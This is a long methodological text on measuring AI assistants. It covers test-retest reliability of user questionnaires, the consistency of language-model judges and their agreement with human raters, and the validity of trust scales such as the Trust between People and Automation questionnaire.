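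The values in the table can't be used to rank the scales. Different people answered the critical-thinking scale at each retest gap, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop from 0.70 to 0.65 may have nothing to do with the longer gap. The nursing scale's 0.95 could mean that the scale is very precise, that the students varied widely, or that they remembered their answers. With 26 people, a correlation of 0.70 for one chatbot has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.86. Pooling the three chatbots would make the correlation look stronger because the researchers deliberately chose a good one, an average one and a poor one.

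The Russian result is harder to interpret than its size suggests. Most respondents knew ChatGPT, but a quarter of the main sample had used more than one generative chatbot. Someone who had ChatGPT in mind in July and another chatbot in September might give different answers, both accurate. A rank correlation would also not show a general rise in ratings.

Many scales have no evidence of test-retest reliability. *Measuring AI Literacy*, by Hargis, summarizes a 2024 review by Lintner of 16 AI literacy scales. Internal consistency was good overall, but reports of test-retest reliability and measurement error were lacking.

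### Why users really change

A rater who scores a saved email twice reads the same words both times, but a user who rates an assistant twice has usually had two weeks of experience in between, and the assistant may have changed as well. A questionnaire can therefore measure users' opinions accurately and still have low test-retest reliability.

Users learn which instructions work, so an assistant that seemed useless in the first week may become useful in the third. But novelty wears off, and an impressive first draft is less impressive after fifty similar ones. People's needs and opinions also change. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that longer use of chatbots can affect loneliness, emotional dependence and beliefs, and calls for studies that track such changes. Those studies are meant to detect change, so a scale that gave the same score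 every time might just be insensitive.

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently at different times, even without an update. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measured the test-retest reliability of several models on standard benchmarks, through both the programming interface that developers use and the chat interface that users see. Two GPT models were less repeatable in the chat interface on all nine benchmarks. The largest gap was for GPT 5.4 in its thinking mode on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where repeatability was 95.9% through the programming interface and 77.5% in the chat interface. Claude Haiku showed little difference. Users who open the same version of an assistant twice may therefore have noticeably different experiences.

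### A design that separates the causes

The developers can separate several of these causes by assigning users at random to three groups after the first questionnaire. Everyone answers it again two weeks later. The average changes below are invented:

| Group | Between the two questionnaires | Average change in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Does not use the assistant | −0.1 |
| Same version | Uses a version that the developers keep fixed | +0.2 |
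| Update | Uses the updated version | +0.6 |

The pause group has no new experience of the assistant, so the correlation between its two sets of scores is the best estimate of the questionnaire's own reliability. Its average change of −0.1 reflects answering twice and whatever else happened in those two weeks. Users who kept the same version gained 0.3 more than the pause group, which is the effect of experience, and the update added another 0.4.

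Twenty users per group would be too few. With a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.75, the difference between two groups' average changes would have a margin of error of about ±0.44 from random error alone, more than the effect of the update. With sixty per group, the margin would be about ±0.25. Both margins will be wider if users also differ in how much they really change.

Every user should also rate a few saved emails on both occasions. The emails stay the same, so if their scores fall along with the pause group's opinion of the assistant, users have probably become stricter. The developers can give the raters saved texts for the same purpose. If a rater's scores stay steady for old texts and rise for new ones, the assistant has probably improved, provided the new tasks are no easier.

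The effects of learning and novelty remain mixed together in the two groups that keep using the assistant. Records of how long users take and how much they rewrite can help separate them, because someone who is learning should need less time. Staggered starts help identify the effects of updates that the developers don't control. If half the users begin two weeks later than the rest and everybody's ratings jump on the same date, a change in the system is probably the cause. If ratings drop in each user's third week, whatever the date, fading novelty is more likely.

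A third questionnaire makes it possible to separate random error from changes in how users rank. Suppose reliability is the same each time, errors on different days are unrelated, and what happens between the second and third sittings doesn't depend on earlier opinions except through the opinion at the second. Each observed correlation is then the reliability multiplied by the stability of users' true opinions over that gap, and the stability over the full period is the product of the two shorter ones. Stability therefore cancels out of this formula:

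reliability = (correlation of 1 and 2 × correlation of 2 and 3) / correlation of 1 and 3

If neighbouring sittings correlate at 0.68 and the first and third at 0.578, reliability is 0.68 × 0.68 / 0.578, or 0.80. The true opinions then correlate at 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85, from one sitting to the next. With only two sittings, the developers would have seen 0.68 and might have blamed the questionnaire for all of the instability. Three sittings work best with a large group and gaps of at least a week or two, because the estimate is unstable in small samples and users who remember their earlier answers violate the assumption that errors are independent across sittings.

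## Language models as raters

Most checks for human raters also work for a model judge, and some are easier. A judge that starts afresh with each text can't remember its earlier scores, so the developers can repeat a test the same afternoon. They need to answer four separate questions:

| Question | What changes between the two sets of scores |
| --- | --- |
| Does the judge repeat itself? | Nothing except chance |
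| Does it survive rewording? | The wording or layout of the prompt, or the order of the answers |
| Do different judges agree? | The model |
| Does the judge agree with people? | A person replaces the model |

A judge can do well on the first three and still fail the fourth.

### Running the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. In SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarized. In MT-Bench, they decided which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better, or declared a tie. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was low for most of them:

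| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations.

Newer models have superseded all three. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had models score essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Across three repeat runs, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. These judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, whereas the older ones sampled their output. The test also covered only 15 essays. Some of the improvement probably comes from better models, but the two studies can't show how much.

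Setting a language model judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts look more certain than they are. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally draws one at random. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable word. Suppose a judge that outputs only "pass" or "fail" gives "pass" a probability of 55% for some email. With sampling, two runs would agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. At temperature 0, the email passes every time. The probability is still 55%, but the developers can no longer see from repeated runs that the decision was close.

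Identical scores on repeat runs are weak evidence that a language model judge is accurate. In a small pilot by Zhu, a judge gave 20 responses exactly the same scores twice. This makes the repeat-run coefficient 1.000 however inaccurate the scores are, and a script applying a fixed but irrelevant rule could get the same result.

Commercial services don't always return the same output for the same input. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The scores for a single text still varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages over 200 texts varied much less, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

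A bad repeat-run result is more useful than a good one, because a judge that contradicts itself can't agree closely with anyone else. Repeated runs with sampling also show which texts are borderline, which a majority vote can take into account. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three runs on SummaC, accuracy against human labels was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points higher than for an average single run. They also report that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

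Repeated voting can't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took repeated votes from single judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. For the Qwen3 models, errors in different votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to only 1.04 independent votes under the formula for correlated judges. The MiniMax models' errors correlated at about 0.68, so five of their votes are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes.

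### Rewording the prompt

A study normally uses one prompt throughout, so any effect of the prompt's wording is the same in every run. Developers can detect this effect only by changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. For a judge that compares two answers, the simplest change is to swap their order. When Yang and colleagues did this, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%.

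Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, developed a more elaborate test. Item response theory comes from the design of exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the properties of each question together, from the pattern of answers. Choi and colleagues put texts in the place of students and differently worded prompts in the place of questions. For each wording, the probability that a text scores at least k is:

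probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (q − b)))

Here q is the quality of the text, which is the same for all wordings of the prompt. The threshold b is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least k, and a is how sharply the scores change with quality. Both a and b can differ between wordings. Suppose a text has a quality of 1.0, a is 2, and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The text then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt moves the threshold to 0.9, the chance falls to 55%.

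In phase one, the researchers compare the original prompt with three slightly altered versions. One has typos in five words, one has three extra line breaks, and one has synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. A judge has to meet two cut-offs:

- Variation between wordings must be below 0.10. For each wording, the method measures how much the estimated quality varies among texts with the same score, and averages this over the scores. The variation is the standard deviation of these averages across wordings, divided by their mean.
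- Marginal reliability must be above 0.7. This is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates.

Phase two compares the judge with people and is meant only for judges that pass phase one. It tests whether the quality gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring texts is as wide for the judge as for people, and measures how far apart their distributions of quality are. The ratio of the gaps should be near 1 and the distance between the distributions should be small, but there are no fixed cut-offs.

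None of the seven judges met both phase-one cut-offs on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, passed on three of four criteria for summaries but varied too much on coherence (0.29). No judge passed on any criterion for images, where variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Marginal reliability for images was still high, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the judges' scores hardly correlated with human scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that the judges and the people were rating different aspects of the images.

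Both cut-offs should be used with care. The 0.10 limit comes from fields such as analytical chemistry, and a judge can meet it even when its scores change. If a new wording lowered every score by one point, texts that shared a score would still share one, and the measured variation would be zero. Developers who release texts above a pass mark should therefore also compare the scores directly.

Choi and colleagues interpret a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Choi and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on their interpretation. When GPT-4o rated how natural chat replies sounded, its marginal reliability was 0.57 with three possible scores and 0.95 with five, although the model's capability can't have changed between the two tests.

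Better instructions can make a model's ratings less sensitive to prompt wording. A more detailed prompt reduced the variation in GPT-4o's naturalness ratings from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. But asking for reasoning increased the variation in GPT-4o mini's ratings on all five criteria, so developers need to test such changes on the model they use as a judge.

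Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, improved the scoring guidelines. They had a model reason to a score for texts that people had already rated, kept only the reasoning that ended in the human score, and condensed it into more explicit guidelines. With these guidelines, different models agreed better with one another and with people. Guidelines made this way reproduce any bad habits of the people who gave the original ratings.

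A handful of wordings is too few for a precise estimate. Zhu simulated studies in which a judge scored 210 responses under three wordings. The coefficient, which is similar to an ICC for absolute agreement, averaged 0.865, but in one study in ten it was below 0.67 or above 0.99.

### Agreement between judges

Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Suppose each judge labels texts as acceptable or unacceptable and gets 20% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the texts. If they mislabel the same texts, they agree on all of them, even though each is still wrong about 20%. Disagreement is easier to interpret because at least one judge must be wrong if the question has a correct answer.

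Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 as judges. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 depending on the criterion. Rank correlations were about equally low, so the judges differed in more than strictness. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between repeated runs of one judge.

Agreement was much higher in *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), which tests whether chatbots refuse to help with research misconduct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 20,548 responses and agreed on 96.3% of them (Cohen's kappa = 0.942).

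Much of the difference is probably due to the task, because it is usually obvious whether a chatbot has refused. The calculation also raises kappa a little. The two figures imply that the judges would agree about 36% of the time by chance, but two judges who use two labels at similar rates should agree by chance at least half the time. The lower figure would make sense if responses to the study's harmless prompts had their own labels, which the judges could not confuse with the others because they had separate instructions for those prompts. For the misconduct requests alone, kappa would be roughly 0.91 to 0.93, which is still very high.

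### Agreement with people

Meguimtsop and colleagues also had three people label 1,000 of the responses. Against the human consensus, kappa was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, so the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The judges agreed with each other even more, though that figure comes from a larger and differently composed set of responses. If the developers had measured only the agreement between judges, they would have overestimated how well the judges match human labels.

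Interpreting a judge's agreement with people requires knowing how well people agree with each other. In one dataset that Yang and colleagues used, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 with people, while people had 0.920 among themselves. In another, consisting of answers to technical questions, the best judge had 0.620 and people had 0.562. A single required kappa would favour the first judge, although the second came closer to the level of agreement among people.

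The choice of human raters also matters. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that experts barely agreed with crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.247). The model judges came closer to the experts, reaching up to 0.726 on factual consistency, but agreement was sometimes negative on fluency. A team that validates its judge against crowdworkers' ratings may therefore choose one that disagrees with experts.

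### When the examiners themselves disagree

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how model judges score answers when experts disagree. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models scored 15 answers from 0 to 10, covering five candidates' responses to three questions. All raters had the question, the official marking rules and an official answer. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners (95% interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among the three model judges from the repeat-run test (0.54 to 0.91).

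Nearly all of the gap comes from three answers to one question, in which the candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Without these answers, the figures are 0.73 and 0.79. Under the marking rules, such an answer scores 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but the rules don't specify how serious a missing citation is.

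| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count this as agreeing with the majority, examiners B and C. Three gave averages between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A's strict reading, but it did so inconsistently, scoring two of the answers 1 and 0.5 and the third 5.5.

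The judges' lack of support for the strict reading is clearer than their support for the lenient one. Only 16 of the 22 judges had averages within the majority's range of 6 to 8, and all three judges in the table rated answer C1 "acceptable", the middle category, which no examiner had used. The evidence is also narrower than the number of judges suggests. The abstract mentions five contested answers, but the classification rests on three, all with the same omission, and only one examiner took the strict view. The study shows that a large and varied group of models can miss a qualified expert's view, but it can't show how often this happens.

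Choosing a judge for its agreement with the experts' average score makes the problem worse. The examiners gave answer C1 scores of 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, so a judge that gives it 5.5 looks almost perfect. A judge that shared examiner A's view would look bad and be rejected. The developers can avoid this by comparing the judge with each expert separately.

The judges' agreement also depended on the materials they shared. Krippendorff's alpha for the three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the marking rules, and to 0.47 when they withheld the official answer instead. Open-ended tasks, such as redrafting an email, often have no official answer.

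### Three statistics that can mislead

Many developers have neither human labels nor a second judge, and may look for a reliability coefficient that needs only one set of verdicts. In September 2026, Zhu argued that three such statistics from classical test theory and its extensions can't measure a judge. Zhu had constructed the short answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 checked against ten-element lists, and so knew the correct verdicts. This made it possible to calculate each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones:

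| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index, pass mark of five elements | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, same pass mark | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are right | 0.928 | 1 |

Two of the first three statistics are higher for the judge, which made mistakes, than for the correct verdicts. If the three measured accuracy, the correct verdicts would score 1 on all of them.

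KR-20 is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no data. It shows whether answers that contain one element tend to contain the others. Zhu's objection to using it for judges is sound. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer, then marked all ten elements present or all ten absent, would get a KR-20 of 1 without reading anything, because its verdicts on the elements would vary together perfectly. The near-identical values in the table are partly luck, as Zhu acknowledges. Scattered errors at the judge's actual rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again.

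The dependability index is a ratio of average squared distances from the pass mark, with measurement error included only in the denominator. An answer far above the mark therefore has a large influence on the index, whereas accuracy counts every decision once. The index can be mistaken for the probability of a correct decision because it runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the pass mark. Zhu is right that the two aren't interchangeable, but this mistake doesn't appear in any of the four closely related papers Zhu reviewed, so the point is a warning about a possible error more than a criticism of current practice.

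Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often an answer's pass or fail matches the result it would get on the whole set. Even perfect verdicts reach only 0.781 because ten elements are a small sample. The developers don't need this estimate if the writing assistant's checklist contains everything they require of an email. If the checklist contains ten of a hundred possible requirements, they may well want to know whether an email would pass with a different ten. However, they would learn about the length of the checklist and almost nothing about the judge.

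The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, so its exact values won't carry over to other studies, but the argument about the formulas doesn't depend on those values. The argument is narrower than the title *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* suggests. The problem arises when one judge with one prompt scores everything, because the data then contain no variation between raters. With several judges or prompt wordings, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which also comes from classical test theory, can separate that variation from the rest.

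### Reporting a model judge

A study that uses a model judge should report:

- **The judge itself.** This means the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings. No judge was best on all four datasets that Yang and colleagues used, and newer MiniMax releases were not reliably better than older ones, so "a recent model" is too vague.
- **Unreadable output.** Zhu's judge gave no usable verdicts for 30 of 210 answers. Its decisions at the pass mark were 92.8% correct without those answers and 79.5% correct if they count as errors.
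- **The distribution of scores.** Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 Thai answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Such a judge can be consistent but can't tell a fair answer from a fairly good one.
- **Repeat runs and rewordings.** The two need separate figures, with the number of runs and wordings. For comparisons of two answers, the study should also report how often swapping them changes the verdict.
- **Agreement with people.** The sample should be random, and the report should include how well the people agreed with each other, who they were and how the judge compares with each of them.
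- **Both kinds of error.** The share of bad texts that the judge passes and the share of good texts that it fails should appear separately for each version of the system.
- **The spread of quality.** Any reliability coefficient needs this beside it and, where correct labels exist, the value that those labels would give.
- **The correlation between errors,** if several judges vote.

Human labels are the main expense. If 40% of each version's texts are unacceptable, the developers need 250 labelled texts per version to obtain about 100 unacceptable ones. If the judge passes ten of those, the 95% interval for its error rate on them is roughly 6% to 17%. That is precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% on the old version from 30% on the new one, but distinguishing 10% from 12% would take thousands of labels.

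## Validity of what is measured

Suppose the writing assistant's sixty users average 5.2 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. The developers want to report that "users trust this assistant". The alpha shows that users answered the items consistently, but they could have done so even if the items measured how much they liked the assistant or how well they thought it wrote, rather than trust.

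Checking the claim requires a definition of trust. Researchers who study trust in AI most often use Lee and See's definition, in which trust is the attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is a property of the assistant. For example, a user with a deadline in five minutes may rely on a draft and send it without trusting it.

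### Evidence for one claim

Researchers usually sort validity evidence by the question it answers:

| Kind of evidence | Question about the trust score | A result that would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the items cover trust and little else? | Most items ask whether the assistant writes well |
| Factor structure | Do the items group together as the theory of trust predicts? | Half the items form a group of their own |
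| Convergent | Does the score rise and fall with other measures of trust? | It is unrelated to an established trust questionnaire |
| Discriminant | Is the score distinct from measures of other things? | It correlates almost perfectly with liking |
| Predictive | Does the score predict what users do later? | Users with high scores check drafts as carefully as everyone else |

Content validity is mostly a matter of expert judgement, which researchers summarize with an index:

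content validity index of an item = experts who rate it relevant / all experts

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, used this index to build a scale of trust in health advice from AI. A language model wrote 60 candidate items, software removed those that were redundant or didn't fit the intended structure, and ten experts rated the remaining 28. The researchers kept the ten items that at least nine experts considered relevant. These ten have an average index of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for all 28, partly because they were selected for their high ratings. A new panel would probably rate them slightly lower.

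Experts can only judge items against a definition, and many trust scales don't define trust clearly. Kopka and colleagues argue that most trust scales measure how trustworthy the system seems. "The AI is dependable" describes the system, whereas "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" describes the user's attitude. A user could agree with the first statement and still be unwilling to act on the advice.

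The strength of discriminant evidence depends on which measures a scale is compared with. The health-advice scale's trust and distrust scores had correlations between −0.25 and 0.25 with reading flow, belief in one's own abilities and several kinds of task load. These are easy tests, because a score that really measured satisfaction with the advice would probably also correlate weakly with these measures. A comparison with satisfaction would be more informative.

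*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* gives an example of two close but separable constructs, trust and value alignment. An assistant politely refuses a student's request for a thesis extension in its user's name, because the user has refused such requests before. The user would have granted this one because the student had a family emergency. Someone could trust an assistant to handle correspondence competently and still find that it does not share their values. Scores for trust and value alignment should therefore correlate, but not so closely that one could replace the other.

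### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis tests whether a few unobserved factors can explain the correlations between items. With one factor, and with all variables standardized, the model is:

answer to an item = loading × factor + error

The model predicts that two items on the same factor will correlate at the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If the items belong to different factors, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors. If the factors correlate at 0.5, the items should correlate at 0.28.

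In exploratory factor analysis, researchers infer the number of factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, they decide in advance which items belong to which factor, then measure how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones. Using different people for the two steps keeps researchers from mistaking a chance pattern in the first sample for a real one. The study that developed the value-alignment scale explored its structure with 607 people and confirmed it with another 259.

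A factor model that fits well does not show that researchers have named the factors correctly. Five items about the assistant's speed would probably form a clean factor even if researchers labelled it "trust". The number of factors also depends on which items the researchers include. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found four factors in surveys of people in China and the United States: emotional trust, trust in competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Other researchers have found two factors in trust questionnaires with different items, and both results can be correct.

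### A sound experiment with the wrong measure

Suppose the developers randomly assign users to the old or new version, and the new version scores 0.6 points higher on the trust questionnaire. Randomization makes it reasonable to conclude that the new version caused the higher scores, but it provides no evidence that the scores measure trust. If the new version compliments users and the questionnaire mainly reflects liking, the experiment has correctly detected an increase in liking, but the developers will report it as an increase in trust.

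| | The questionnaire measures trust | The questionnaire measures liking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Users assigned at random** | The new version increases trust | The new version increases liking, under the name of trust |
| **Users choose their version** | People who already trust AI may have chosen the new version | People who already like AI may have chosen the new version |

Counterbalancing does not provide evidence about the measure itself either. Of the three kinds of validity evidence in the SPHERE review, only the use of established questionnaires does, and its value depends on how well those questionnaires have been tested with AI systems.

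### The most used trust questionnaire

Researchers who study trust in AI most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven items on trust and five on distrust, each answered from 1 to 7. Jian and colleagues found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between trust and distrust and concluded that they were opposite ends of one dimension. Some later researchers have therefore reverse-scored the distrust items and combined all twelve into one score, while others have calculated separate scores for trust and distrust.

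*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) tested the questionnaire with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The AI behaved well in one video, chosen at random, and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

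The researchers compared a model with one factor and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust:

| Measure of fit | What it describes | Cut-off | One factor | Two factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSEA | Misfit, allowing for the model's complexity | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between predicted and observed correlations | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which no items are related | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

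The one-factor model misses all three cut-offs. The two-factor model fits clearly better but still misses the RMSEA cut-off, so some items must be related in ways that two factors don't explain.

The one-factor model underestimates the correlation between the third and fourth items, which are both about distrust. Their loadings in that model are 0.66 and 0.75, which predict a correlation of 0.49. In the two-factor model both loadings are 0.82, which predicts a correlation of 0.67.

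Both scores had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, and an omega of 0.95 and 0.89. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). If distrust were simply low trust, the two correlations in each pair would be about equally strong, with opposite signs.

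Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 across all participants, some of whom saw good behaviour and others bad. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. The second figure is more relevant to the developers, because their users all rate one assistant, and it makes a single score even harder to justify.

The questionnaire also distinguished the good videos from the bad ones, with trust in the chatbot averaging 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't. This is necessary evidence but not very specific, because a chatbot that makes such mistakes would also score badly on a questionnaire about competence or liking. Even without mistakes, the chatbot's 4.57 was only slightly above the middle of the range, so there is no obvious score at which the developers could say that users trust their assistant.

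### Wording as a rival explanation

All the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative ones. Some people answer negative statements differently whatever the subject, and this alone can produce a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it has distorted results for questionnaires on usability and website appearance. They keep the two factors because theories of trust give independent reasons for distinguishing trust from distrust. For example, someone may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust it as a source of scientific references.

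The theory makes two factors plausible, but the data can't show whether the second factor reflects distrust or negative wording. Researchers could test this by adding items such as "I am not confident in the AI". These items should group with the distrust items if wording causes the second factor, or with the trust items, but with the opposite sign, if distrust is a separate attitude.

An earlier version of the study, the preprint *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to the older questionnaire. It had the same number of participants and also covered a newer eight-item trust scale, which performed well. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found the older questionnaire's quality "somewhat acceptable", and only after they removed items and used two factors. They called for further work on the questionnaire or a new scale. The published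 version keeps all twelve items and recommends using them as two scores. Readers who know only the preprint might drop items that the published version keeps.

### Studies that combined all twelve items

Combining the items can give very different users the same score. Suppose a newcomer has no strong opinion of the writing assistant and averages 2.0 for both trust and distrust. An experienced user trusts its tone but has caught it inventing dates, and averages 5.0 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. With the five distrust items reversed, by subtracting each answer from 8, the combined averages are:

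newcomer: (7 × 2.0 + 5 × (8 − 2.0)) / 12 = 3.67

experienced user: (7 × 5.0 + 5 × (8 − 6.2)) / 12 = 3.67

A combined score can also hide the effect of an update. If the new version shows its sources and this raises trust by 0.5 points and distrust by 0.7, the combined average stays the same.

Some earlier studies that combined trust and distrust into one score are still right, because the combined score moves in the right direction when trust rises and distrust falls. In the validation study, the well-behaved systems scored about 2.3 points higher for trust and 2.3 points lower for distrust, so a combined score would have shown the difference just as clearly. The most doubtful studies are those that found no difference or interpreted a low score as distrust when it might have meant a lack of experience. Researchers can calculate separate trust and distrust scores if they still have the individual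 answers, but not from the combined average alone.

### What carries over to a new setting

The questionnaire had been tested successfully with older kinds of automation long before researchers applied it to AI, usually with a few words changed. Some of that evidence still applies. If an item was clear to people who used automated systems in 2008, it is probably clear to chatbot users. But the factor structure, the reliability and the correlations with other measures all depend on who answers the questionnaire and what system they are asked about.

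*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* shows how much the fit of a scale's factor model can change with the system being rated. It tested the scale, which measures how cooperative a partner seems, in three settings: a card game with 94 players, a fact-checking task in which 182 people used four versions of a chatbot, and a trip planner for electric cars with 133 users. A one-factor model fitted the answers well for a chatbot version that failed at its task (CFI 0.95) but poorly for a version that did the task and also supplied sources (CFI 0.80), although the same people answered the same items about both.

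The developers of the writing assistant therefore need some evidence from their own users, but sixty people are too few for a factor analysis. A common rule is to have twenty people per estimated quantity. The two-factor model of the twelve trust items has 25 such quantities (twelve loadings, twelve error variances and one correlation between factors), which would require 500 people. The developers can instead use the two published scores, check that no item correlates negatively with the rest of its scale, and report that they took the structure from earlier research.

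### Scales for cooperation and teaming

The card-game study also tested a scale of teaming, which covers the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the user's own contribution. Participants played with another person, with an agent that followed rules taken from human play, and with an agent that had learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They rated each partner from 1 to 6:

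| Average rating | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the user's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming: all items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The researchers had predicted this order because the learned agent's moves are hard for people to interpret. The small lead of human partners over the rule-based agent is less convincing, because participants found out whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire. Some may have rated the label rather than the partner.

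Ratings of the user's own contribution hardly changed between partners, and their Cronbach's alpha was only 0.37 to 0.50 in the card game. The researchers suspect that people describe themselves as cooperative whatever happens. Including these items in the overall teaming score makes differences between partners look smaller. The human and the learned agent differ by 2.0 points on the partner's contribution but only 1.2 on the overall score. The three parts of the score are better reported separately, as are trust and distrust.

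Discriminant evidence for the cooperativity scale is weak. Its scores correlated with the partner's perceived competence at 0.74 on average, and at 0.84 for human partners. The researchers expected weaker correlations with warmth and usefulness, but these were also strong, at 0.57 and 0.53. Participants answered all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a general good or bad impression may have raised every correlation. The researchers recommend collecting the measures at different times and comparing the scores with task performance and errors, which they did not do themselves.

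### Self-reports and behaviour

Kopka and colleagues did compare trust scores with behaviour. They gave 385 people in the United Kingdom a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read advice from a language model and decided again. For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first decision, and the researchers recorded whether they switched to it:

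| Questionnaire score | Correlation with following the advice | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Distrust of the health advice | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Trust between People and Automation | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
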